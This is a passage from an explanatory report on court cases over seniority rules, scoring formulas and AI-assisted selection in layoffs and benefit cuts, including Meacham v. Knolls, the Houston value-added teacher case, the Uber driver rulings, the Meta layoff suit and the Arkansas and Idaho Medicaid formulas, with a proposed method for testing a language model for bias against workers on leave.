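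In its commentary *Rolls Royce plc v Unite the Union*, Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions, welcomed the ruling. It said a different outcome would have made it easier for employers to adopt subjective criteria, and so to target union activists, as some foremen once did.

Last in, first out is the layoff rule that employees can check most easily, but it is also the riskiest under British age law. The High Court judge in the same case said that a scheme based only on length of service might be objectionable. The website agediscrimination.info calls such a scheme almost certainly unlawful. That seems a little too confident, since an employer could try to justify one on its own facts.

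### How US law protects seniority

American law is much more favourable to seniority. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Section 703(h) lets employers treat people differently under a genuine ("bona fide") seniority system if the differences do not result from an intention to discriminate. Unequal effects alone do not make the system unlawful.

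*Teamsters v. United States* (1977) shows how much inequality the law allows in a seniority system. A national trucking company had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. In 1971, only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black. A city driver who moved to a long-distance job lost the seniority that counted for purposes such as layoffs and started at the bottom of the list. The company's earlier discrimination therefore continued to affect who would be laid off first.

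The Supreme Court acknowledged this but upheld the seniority system, because the company and the union had not created or kept it in order to discriminate. Workers who proved that the company had unlawfully refused them a long-distance job after Title VII took effect could still receive the seniority they would otherwise have had.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of layoffs in *Firefighters v. Stotts* (1984). A judge had ordered Memphis not to reduce the proportion of Black employees in certain fire department ranks, so the city laid off or demoted some white employees with more seniority. The Court held that the judge should not have overridden the seniority system.

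A drawback of the exemption is that a genuine seniority system would be lawful under Title VII even if it hurt white women as much as the tenure rules in Kalev's study did. Employers cannot get this protection for other criteria by calling them seniority. In *California Brewers Association v. Bryant* (1980), the Supreme Court described a seniority system as one in which employees' rights improve as their service grows. A model's judgment of an employee's whole file would not qualify as a seniority system just because the file includes a hiring date.

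The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) has its own exemption for seniority systems. The Act protects only people aged 40 or over, so younger workers cannot use it to bring the kind of claim that worried Rolls-Royce.

### Discretion as an employment practice

Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied for four supervisory posts at Fort Worth Bank and Trust, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank, which had about 80 employees, had no precise criteria for promotion and relied on the judgment of supervisors who knew the candidates. Earlier disparate-impact cases had mostly concerned fixed requirements, such as tests and diplomas, and the bank argued that the doctrine did not cover discretionary decisions.

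In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that discretionary decisions are exempt from disparate-impact claims. The Court reasoned that an employer could otherwise escape the doctrine by combining a discriminatory test with an interview, and that supervisors might have unconscious prejudices without intending to discriminate. An employer therefore cannot avoid a disparate-impact claim by replacing a points scheme with holistic judgment.

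Employees still have to identify the practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult when many managers use their discretion differently. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that about 1.5 million women could not sue together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions. A single model that ranked everyone under the same instructions would be much easier to identify as a common practice, and easier to test if employees could get access to it.

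### The layoffs at Knolls

The fullest American example of a layoff matrix comes from the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, which designed nuclear reactors for the US Navy. For the 1996 fiscal year, the government cut the laboratory's staffing limit by 108. The laboratory also needed to hire 35 people with skills it lacked, so it had to remove 143 existing jobs. More than 100 employees took a buyout, and managers chose 31 others to lay off.

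The Second Circuit's *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2004) describes a layoff scheme in which managers scored employees on four criteria, each worth up to ten points. It also reports the findings of Janice Madden, the employees' statistical expert.

| Criterion | How managers awarded points | Effect on who lost their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Average of the two latest appraisals | Very little |
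| Flexibility | Whether the person's skills were useful elsewhere in the laboratory, and whether the person could retrain | Large |
| Critical skills | How important the skills were to continuing work, and how easily the laboratory could find them elsewhere | Large |
| Service | 2 points for two to five years, rising in steps to 10 for more than twenty | None |

Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40, even though the service points might be expected to protect older staff. The Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, gives the ages at each stage.

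| Group | People | Aged 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff after the buyouts | 2,063 | 58% |
| Staff whom managers scored | 245 | 73% |
| Staff laid off | 31 | 97% |

The disparity grew because older workers were more likely to be in the groups that managers scored, and then more likely to score badly within them. If managers had drawn 31 names at random from the 245, about 23 would have been 40 or over. Madden put the odds of drawing at least 30 workers that old at 1 in 1,260. Even after allowing for differences between the individual matrices, she put the odds at about 1 in 73.

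Madden's figures do not prove that managers were prejudiced. Some older engineers may have had skills that the laboratory no longer needed, though Madden concluded that surplus skills could not explain the gap. But a manager judging whether someone can retrain can easily rely on a stereotype about age. A language model could do the same, and the age bias that Bone and colleagues found is a good reason to test a model before using it to score flexibility.

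Knolls had planned to check for unequal effects, but a human resources employee compared the average age of the whole workforce before and after the layoffs instead of comparing layoff rates. Madden pointed out that the laboratory could have dismissed its 31 oldest employees without changing that average much. For example, if the average age was 43 and the 31 people were all 60, the average would fall by only about three months.

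Other reviewers missed the problem too. A board of senior managers considered whether the ratings were accurate but did not look at age. The chief counsel's paralegal checked the arithmetic, and the counsel asked some managers for their reasons. Kalev found that in-house legal review protected diversity, but at Knolls the lawyer evidently did not think he had to investigate the ages on the list.

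### Who had to prove that the criteria were reasonable

Twenty-eight of the employees sued. In 2000 a jury found that Knolls had not intended to discriminate but that its process had an unlawful disparate impact. The jury's awards ranged from about $69,000 to more than $1.1 million.

Under the ADEA, an employer has a defence if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This standard is easier to meet than Title VII's, which requires an employer to show that a criterion is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employee can also win under Title VII by identifying an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In its 2004 ruling for the employees, the Second Circuit said Knolls could have used tests less vulnerable to managers' bias. That argument became much weaker once the standard was reasonableness, because a criterion can be reasonable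 without being the best available.

In 2006 the appeals court changed its mind and ruled for Knolls because the employees had not proved the criteria unreasonable. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2008. It held that the employer bears the burden of persuasion on reasonableness, so the employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Employees must still identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

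The Supreme Court did not decide whether Knolls's criteria were reasonable, and it had declined to consider whether giving managers such broad discretion could be reasonable. In December 2009, the Second Circuit ordered a new trial. Knolls protested in its *Conditional Cross-Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2010) that it had already given overwhelming evidence. It had trained its managers and given them written definitions, and its expert had testified that the same four criteria were the core of most reasonable systems.

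That evidence supports the choice of criteria better than it supports the scores. Nearly any employer would want to keep flexible people with critical skills. The employees' stronger argument was that managers had too few checks on how they decided who those people were. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, issued a regulation on what makes a factor reasonable. Considerations included whether the employer limited supervisors' discretion and whether it assessed the effect on older workers.

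### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has since largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review their pending cases. The EEOC then told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact by September 30, 2025.

The order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the ADEA in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Employees can still bring their own claims, as those suing Meta have done, and states can enforce their own laws. The order also leaves the ban on intentional discrimination in place.

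But a private claim of this kind is expensive. The *Meacham* employees needed a statistician and years of litigation, and the liability trial alone lasted five weeks, with more than 40 witnesses. The EEOC supported them in the appeals court, but a worker laid off today can expect much less help from the agency. A disparity is also hard for one person to see. Haycocks could at least compare his own marks with his own work, whereas Madden needed the ages and scores of hundreds of people.

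### Building a selection that can survive a challenge

The Rolls-Royce agreements show what an employer can do before anyone sues. The company and the union had agreed on the criteria years before the layoffs, so nobody could choose them to remove a particular person. At least two assessors completed each matrix, and at least one had to know the person and the work well. Assessors normally considered no more than the past two years.

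A separate checker then reviewed between a third and a half of the assessments. The checker confirmed the years of service, absences and arithmetic, looked for the unusually harsh or generous marking that makes performance ratings noisy, and could send odd results back to the original assessors to reconsider.

Employees at high risk of layoff could get feedback in person before the appeal stage. They received their own ratings and the highest and lowest scores in their group. This was more than Haycocks ever saw, and the company did not have to hand over every colleague's form to provide it. But employees would not have learned from it how close they were to the cutoff, which a company could disclose without naming anyone.

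An employer that wants a language model to do the scoring could keep most of these safeguards. It would have to fix the criteria, the instructions and the model version before scoring any real files. It would also need to keep the evidence from the file for each mark and have someone who knows the work check that the evidence supports the mark. Brandt could then answer that the three bad months coincided with a parent's operation.

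The courts would be more likely to ask whether Brandt had the chance to give that answer while the employer was still willing to change the list than to decide how many points it is worth.

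## Lawsuits by workers who say software selected them

Brandt can give that answer only after learning which factors the model used. Teachers in Houston, drivers for Uber and Ola, and employees of Meta sued over decisions they blamed on software, and none could see how the software worked.

### A score nobody in Houston could recompute

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by value-added scores, which are estimates based on pupils' test results. Boyd used the same kind of estimate in the New York simulation. The district licensed its statistical model, EVAAS, from the software company SAS.

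The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a calculation that compared the growth in a class's test results with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The result put the teacher in one of five bands. For example, if a class's growth was 3.0 points below average and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's result would be −2.0, in the second-lowest band. With the same standard error, growth 3.1 points below average would give about −2.07, in the lowest band.

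In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of removing at least 85% of its "ineffective" teachers. It removed only 20% to 25% of them in each of the next few years. The district said it never dismissed anyone on scores alone. But it had told four teachers by letter that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for their pupils' lack of progress, and the letters cited value-added scores.

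The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss their main claim, on due process. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states and their agencies from taking a person's property without a fair procedure, and a teacher's right to continue under a contract counts as property. Earlier rulings that bound the court require a school district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.

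The district could not meet that standard. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores itself. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert tried to reproduce the scores and failed, despite seeing much more of the code than any teacher could.

Publishing the formula would have solved only part of the problem, because each score also depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify any one of them. Owens has the same problem in the federal layoff, on a much smaller scale.

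Smith relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. They had a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because experts broadly accept urine tests for drugs but were still arguing about whether value-added scores measured good teaching.

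The district replied that teachers had no right to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. Smith pointed out that an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The district also said that an officer hearing a dismissal case could ignore the score. Smith found this impossible to believe because the district had a policy of removing most teachers who scored badly.

The ruling did not require SAS to reveal its trade secrets. Smith wrote that if a public agency cannot give its employees due process while using a secret formula, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the formula stay secret.

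Smith was concerned about whether SAS had calculated each score correctly from the right data. The teachers also argued that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for dismissal. They lost on that point because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. A school district could therefore use a crude formula to dismiss people if it let them check the result.

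The teachers also alleged that the district pressured supervisors to make their classroom ratings match the scores. The district denied this, and Smith dismissed the related equal protection claim without deciding whether the allegation was true. If it was, the classroom ratings gave teachers little protection against a wrong score, even though a person had assigned them.

The case never went to trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported in October that the district had settled and would pay $237,000 in legal fees. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. The agreement does not rule out a formula that teachers can test. The district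 had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the local union's president said it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Uber and Ola drivers relied on European data protection law, which covers private companies too. Most of them worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands.

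The first rulings, in March 2021, were mixed. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) reports that the district court ordered Ola to disclose more about the data behind suspensions and penalties on drivers' pay. Ola's automatic deductions from earnings counted as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU. But the court accepted that people had made Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers.

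The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about Uber on April 4, 2023, when it ruled on three linked cases. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* describes them:

- Four drivers wanted to know why Uber had deactivated them for alleged fraud.
- Six drivers wanted data from Uber, including information on how it set fares and matched drivers with passengers.
- Three drivers wanted data from Ola, which used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings.

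Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the deactivations counted as solely automated only if no person had been meaningfully involved. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each fraud signal manually. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation case, notes that nobody had heard the drivers' side. Uber did not show what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or give examples of drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

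Uber lost because it had so little evidence that its staff in Kraków had carried out a real review, though they may have opened every file. The drivers did not have to prove what had happened there. An employer relying on human review would therefore need to record what the reviewer examined and whether the worker had a chance to respond. Uber maintained that the review was meaningful and that the ruling concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

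The court also treated some much smaller decisions as automated decisions with significant effects. One fare makes little difference to a driver, but Uber's pricing system sets the fare for every trip, and together those fares determine the driver's income. Daily productivity scores might have a significant effect in the same way if an employer later adds them up to choose whom to lay off, though the court did not consider that situation.

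According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weights in aggregate form, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets and, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), help people evade their fraud checks. The barrister who wrote that account had advised the drivers' lawyer. The court held that these concerns could justify withholding some details but not everything. It granted most of the requests but refused one driver's.

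The drivers received less information than the Houston teachers needed. A driver who learns that cancelled trips counted heavily towards a fraud score can dispute the trips, but cannot recalculate the score from aggregate weights. Under the reasoning in the Houston case, a public employer that dismissed people based on such a score would probably have to disclose much more.

The Amsterdam court also read the right to this explanation as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company with genuine human review might owe its workers less information about the algorithm than a company with none. The EU Court of Justice's later ruling in *SCHUFA* reduces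 this problem where the final decision draws strongly on a score.

Even after winning, the drivers struggled to get an explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of them. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* says Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the appeals court had already dismissed, and nothing meaningful about the automated part. The penalties accrued at €4,000 a day for 146 days. By the time of the ruling, the most recent disputed deactivation was nearly three years old.

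In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human was involved when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. On October 8 the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber had stopped the violations but appealed the fine, and that no court had given a final decision.

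Drivers' income is also still in dispute. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective action, a foundation alleges that Uber's automated fares and ride allocation breach Article 22.

### What Meta's employees allege

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On July 13, 26 of the people it had selected sued in federal court in California, under the names Does 1 to 26. They allege that Meta used a "constellation" of AI-assisted systems to score, rank and select employees. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems they describe:

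- Metamate, an internal assistant based on a language model, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, browsing history and messages
- dashboards that counted each employee's use of AI in tokens, the small units of text that language models process
- performance reviews written or assessed with AI tools

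All 26 workers had taken or sought protected leave, or had asked for a disability accommodation, in the two years before the layoffs. They say the systems kept measuring people on leave, so their scores fell. According to their complaint, many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*).

Meta denies this. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, said in a court declaration that business leaders selected workers using documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Doan said that AI made none of the selections and that leave and disability played no part.

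Meta's claim that people made every selection and the employees' claim that software affected who lost their jobs could both be true. If AI-assisted reviews or activity scores had lowered someone's performance rating, a manager could have chosen that person based on the rating without seeing the scores. No court or arbitrator has found that this happened.

Some of the allegations are not about software. One man says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would lead to his being selected for layoff. If he could prove it, he might have a strong claim even if nobody at Meta had used AI in the layoffs.

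### Why the judge refused a temporary order

On July 17, Judge William Orrick denied the employees' request for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have delayed their departures, due to begin on July 22. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", but he did not find that they were likely to win. The two sides' statements conflicted sharply, and the employees had not yet been able to test Meta's account through discovery.

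Orrick also considered whether the employees would suffer harm that money could not repair later. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that they listed five kinds:

- loss of employer-sponsored health insurance
- loss of protected leave time
- loss of shares they had not yet earned outright
- loss of work visas and immigration status
- loss of any chance to undo the layoff once it was final

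Orrick held that an arbitrator could use damages, back pay or similar relief to remedy all of these harms except the loss of immigration status. This is hard on someone who loses health insurance during pregnancy, but it follows the usual rule for emergency orders. Four employees had visas sponsored by Meta, and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, and ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

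Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...* (2026) reports that Orrick also said the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". The remark describes their lack of evidence and is not a finding that Meta's account is true. The employees know when they were on leave and that Meta selected them, but they have to infer what happened in between.

The Houston teachers did not witness the decisions about them either. But by the time Smith ruled, three years into their case, they had obtained the district's written targets, its sworn answers and its admission that nobody could reproduce a score. The Meta employees had filed their complaint only four days before Orrick ruled. In Amsterdam, the drivers' lack of knowledge mattered less because Uber had to support its claim that people had reviewed their cases. California's SB 947 will similarly shift the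 burden of proof from July 2027, but only in cases that public officials bring.

Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* lists an August 24, 2026 hearing on a preliminary injunction as the next step. The injunction could keep the employees in their jobs longer. The outcome does not seem to have been widely reported, and the allegations about how Meta chose people for layoffs remain unproved.

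### Arbitration as a barrier

Like most American workers, the Meta employees had agreed to take workplace disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury, so Orrick would not decide whether the layoffs were discriminatory. Their lawsuit asks only that they keep their jobs until arbitrators have ruled. Arbitration also weakened that request, because Orrick expected that arbitrators could compensate the employees later.

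The arbitration hearings are individual and confidential. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, and it might suit someone with a simple error, such as twelve weeks of leave that payroll never recorded. It is much less suitable for a claim about a whole system, because the evidence may have to cover hundreds of people, as Madden's did at Knolls. If the Meta employees go through 26 separate hearings, each employee may have to obtain similar data and pay an expert to analyse it.

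Even a worker who proves a system discriminatory has "no way of sharing that information with other employees", according to Christine Webber, an employment lawyer quoted by Reuters. Reuters gives arbitration and workers' poor knowledge of the software as reasons why a widely predicted wave of AI employment lawsuits has not happened. The scarcity of such lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that employers are using these systems fairly.

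### Protected leave recorded as low output

The employees' central complaint could arise without any AI. US law forbids employers from treating family or medical leave as a "negative factor" in a layoff, but a simple count of work done can penalize employees who took leave, even if no one intends it.

Suppose a firm has to lay off one of three people and ranks them by the number of tasks they completed in 26 weeks. One of them, Vega, was on parental leave for 12 of those weeks.

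| Worker | Weeks worked | Tasks completed | Tasks per week worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega | 14 | 140 | 10 |
| Moss | 26 | 208 | 8 |
| Novak | 26 | 182 | 7 |

Vega ranks last by total tasks but first by tasks per week worked, and under the second measure Novak loses the job. Using a language model instead of a formula does not avoid this problem. If Vega's file shows 140 tasks and does not mention the leave, nothing in it would lead the model to treat the figure as anything but low output.

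With a formula, the firm can correct this by dividing each worker's total by the number of weeks worked. Vega can check the number of weeks against payslips, and Novak can see why the order changed. But this correction fails when the whole workforce's figures are rising. Suppose colleagues send an AI assistant 100 requests a week for 14 weeks and then 200 a week for 12, an average of about 146. If Vega matched them before going on leave at the end of week 14, Vega's average is 100, nearly a third below theirs. A fair formula would compare Vega with colleagues over the same 14 weeks.

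Some cases need a correction other than dividing output by weeks worked. If a person was away for the whole period, there are no weeks to divide by, so the rule needs a substitute, such as the previous period's figure. Dividing by weeks also doesn't help a person who was present every week but whose disability slows their work. The employer would have to judge what output to expect given the disability and any accommodation, which a formula cannot do on its own.

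In principle, a language model could handle these cases more flexibly by discounting the months Vega was on leave. But a model given the leave dates could also count the leave against Vega, and some managers in the July survey had AI consider sick days or medical leave. If the employer removes the dates, the model has no explanation for the long gap in Vega's record.

The employer could calculate the adjusted figures first and give the model only those figures. The model would still read the written parts of the file, where a manager may have called Vega "less visible this year" or left Vega out of an account of a project that finished during the leave. An instruction to ignore leave may not prevent either from influencing the model, because neither mentions leave.

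The employer would therefore have to test the adjustment. It could take files from people who had taken no leave and make a second version of each, adding twelve weeks of leave and removing the work and messages from those weeks. It would then have the model rank each version many times against the same colleagues, in separate requests so that the model never saw both versions together. If the versions with leave ranked lower on average, the adjustment would have failed.

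Vega would need the model, the instructions and the colleagues' files to run that test. If the firm used a published formula, Vega could spot a missing adjustment just by reading it.

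## Formulas and scores in benefit cuts

Vega could find an adjustment missing from a published formula, but someone with authority would still have to add it. Agencies in Arkansas, Idaho and Australia ended up in court after they cut benefits or demanded repayments using calculations far simpler than those in a language model. Australia's calculation involved little more than division and subtraction.

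### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgment

ARChoices, an Arkansas Medicaid programme, pays for home help for people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. For about 17 years, under this programme and its predecessors, nurses decided how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal database Midpage. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgment with a classification formula called Resource Utilization Groups. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* explains that the formula sorts people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Each group gets a fixed number of hours. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, but those who met special criteria could get more.

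The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says federal officials approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. Such a tool is appealing because two people with the same needs should not get different hours just because different nurses visited them. De Liban, a lawyer for the recipients, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that the department had previously used an electronic assessment while leaving nurses free to depart from it.

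The people who sued said the switch had reduced their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. For somebody who had been getting 56 hours a week, this would leave about 32, or roughly four and a half hours a day for meals, washing, dressing and using the toilet. The consequences they described included going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatments, according to Midpage. These harms suggest that the new hours were too few for the people who sued. A large cut alone does not prove a formula wrong, because the nurses might have been generous.

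Some of the wrong cuts followed from accurate answers. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) reports that an amputee lost hours of care because an assessor recorded no foot problems. A nurse would have known that a person without a foot may need more help than a person with a sore foot, but under the formula, nurses who saw the mistake had no discretion to restore the hours.

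Seven recipients sued in January 2017. State law requires an agency to give public notice of a new rule, and they argued that the department's notice had never mentioned the formula. They did not base their legal case on the hours being wrong. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, decided that November, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. It agreed that they would probably win on the notice, that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first, and that money could not repair the harm. Judge Orrick took the opposite view of most of the Meta employees' losses, which is understandable because back pay can replace a missed salary, while a later payment cannot undo the harm to someone who has already gone hungry.

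On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted the rules properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and a legislative council approved it the same week. Legislators who heard from disabled recipients were uneasy, and two health committees recommended against the department's rules, but a subcommittee cleared them. Its chairman, Kim Hammer, said the formula was "not the system we want", according to the newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

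The recipients showed that the department had adopted its formula improperly, and the department responded by adopting the same formula again. Their victory gave them more time and made the method public, but it did not authorize anyone to award more hours based on a person's individual needs.

### Idaho's hidden spreadsheet

Idaho used a statistical score to set annual budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. Each budget limits how much a person may spend on state-funded support for living at home or in the community instead of in an institution. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), given to a US Senate committee, describes what happened when many of these budgets suddenly fell. Eppink represented the people who sued. One client, a 40-year-old man, had his budget cut from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor had noted that he would lose skills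 and independence with less support.

Eppink wrote to the agency to ask how it had turned assessments into budgets, and its lawyers replied that the method was a trade secret. Within weeks of the lawsuit, a federal court ordered the agency to disclose the method, which was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) sets out the calculation:

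1. An assessor visits the person, usually with a guardian or relative present, and ticks boxes on a six-page form about needs such as feeding, mobility and using the toilet.
2. The assessor copies the answers into the spreadsheet, which starts from a fixed sum.
3. The spreadsheet adds or subtracts a set amount for each answer.
4. The total becomes the budget, and the person has to plan the year's services within it.

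One claimant, K.C., started at $24,476.75 for 2011 to 2012. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the figure to about $30,168. The remaining answers then changed it again.

K.C. could have checked that arithmetic on the back of the letter, but not why her age should cost her $3,190.68. An analyst at the department had produced those amounts with statistical software that predicted people's spending from their assessments and past spending. Even with perfect records, a formula like this measures people's needs by what the state used to pay.

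The department began with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 of the records. The court said 66% had been excluded, though its own figures work out to nearly 80%.

The department replied that the remaining sample was still large enough. That could be true if the lost records resembled the remaining ones, but the department's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because its record-keeping had changed. The judge also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

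Officials themselves estimated that the tool gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants. The department pointed out that the average participant used less than the full budget, and the judge answered that this did nothing for the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small. Staff could review a budget by hand until the department abolished this step, called reconsideration, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People who asked for a review presumably had better reason to complain than most, so this does not mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong, but it is still a very high rate for a tool that the department then left to run with less human checking.

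The department had never counted how many people got too little, and it had not recalculated the tool every year, although it knew it should. A programme manager said the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit was running. The lawsuit exposed the tool's errors, but it may also have delayed their correction.

Nobody at the department could explain the cuts either. They came after the statistical model was refitted, so a person's budget could fall by a third even if nothing in that person's life had changed. When Eppink's team questioned officials under oath, each named a colleague who might know the reason, until one named the official the team had questioned first.

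### Appeals that could not correct a budget

A claimant who thought a budget was too low could ask a programme manager to review it. The manager could raise it only if the person's "health and safety" required more. The legislature had imposed that test in 2011, but nobody had defined it. If the manager refused, the refusal letter gave no reason. In a later appeal over the person's service plan, a hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not change the budget.

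Most claimants could not have appealed without help. A service coordinator told the court that almost none of her clients could have filled in the request for a hearing. 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative, and the department no longer paid coordinators specifically to pursue appeals. The programme manager answered "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the department made sure that appeals got filed for people with nobody to help them.

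The inputs were hard to correct too. Part of each budget depended on a 20-page booklet in which the assessor rated how well the person could do everyday tasks, such as asking for food to be passed. The assessor copied the scores by hand onto three worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them. The department also kept the booklet out of appeal hearings because its publisher feared losing money if people copied it. The judge observed that claimants could not prove an error in the booklet if they were not allowed to show it.

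In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it took people's benefits arbitrarily, in breach of due process. The department had to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons, find each participant a competent person to help with an appeal, and work with the claimants' lawyers to improve and test the tool. It also had to let claimants use the relevant pages of the booklet as evidence. A court could limit further copying, so the publisher would lose little. By contrast, in Houston the following year, Judge Smith was prepared to overturn the policy but leave the formula a trade secret.

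Idaho's process was therefore faulty throughout, from the data behind the formula to the appeal. Disclosing the spreadsheet was necessary, but the claimants still had to spend more than $40,000 on three experts to find out what was wrong with it. Their lawyers and paralegals also worked over 2,000 hours, and no single claimant could have done all this to dispute one year's budget.

### Ten years without a replacement

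The parties settled, and the department agreed to build a new tool. It then chose another commercial assessment. The publisher would not release the manual to claimants, although Eppink notes that it sold the manual on its website for $130. The court sided with the claimants, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

The department missed a June 2022 court deadline. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge held it in contempt but accepted that it had made serious efforts and that the question was close. The Idaho Legislature's briefing paper *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) says the state has had to go "back to square one". The department could have avoided some of this by asking, before it signed a contract, whether claimants could see the manual.

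Meanwhile, a much cruder mechanical rule protects the claimants. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 1, 2011, until a new tool is ready. Claimants can check this against their old letters, and the state could apply the rule to everybody at once. The rule is probably too generous to some people whose needs have fallen, and it doesn't set budgets for newcomers. An employer that has to lay off two of ten people has no equivalent, because it cannot keep all ten while it looks for a better method.

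### Robodebt's arithmetic

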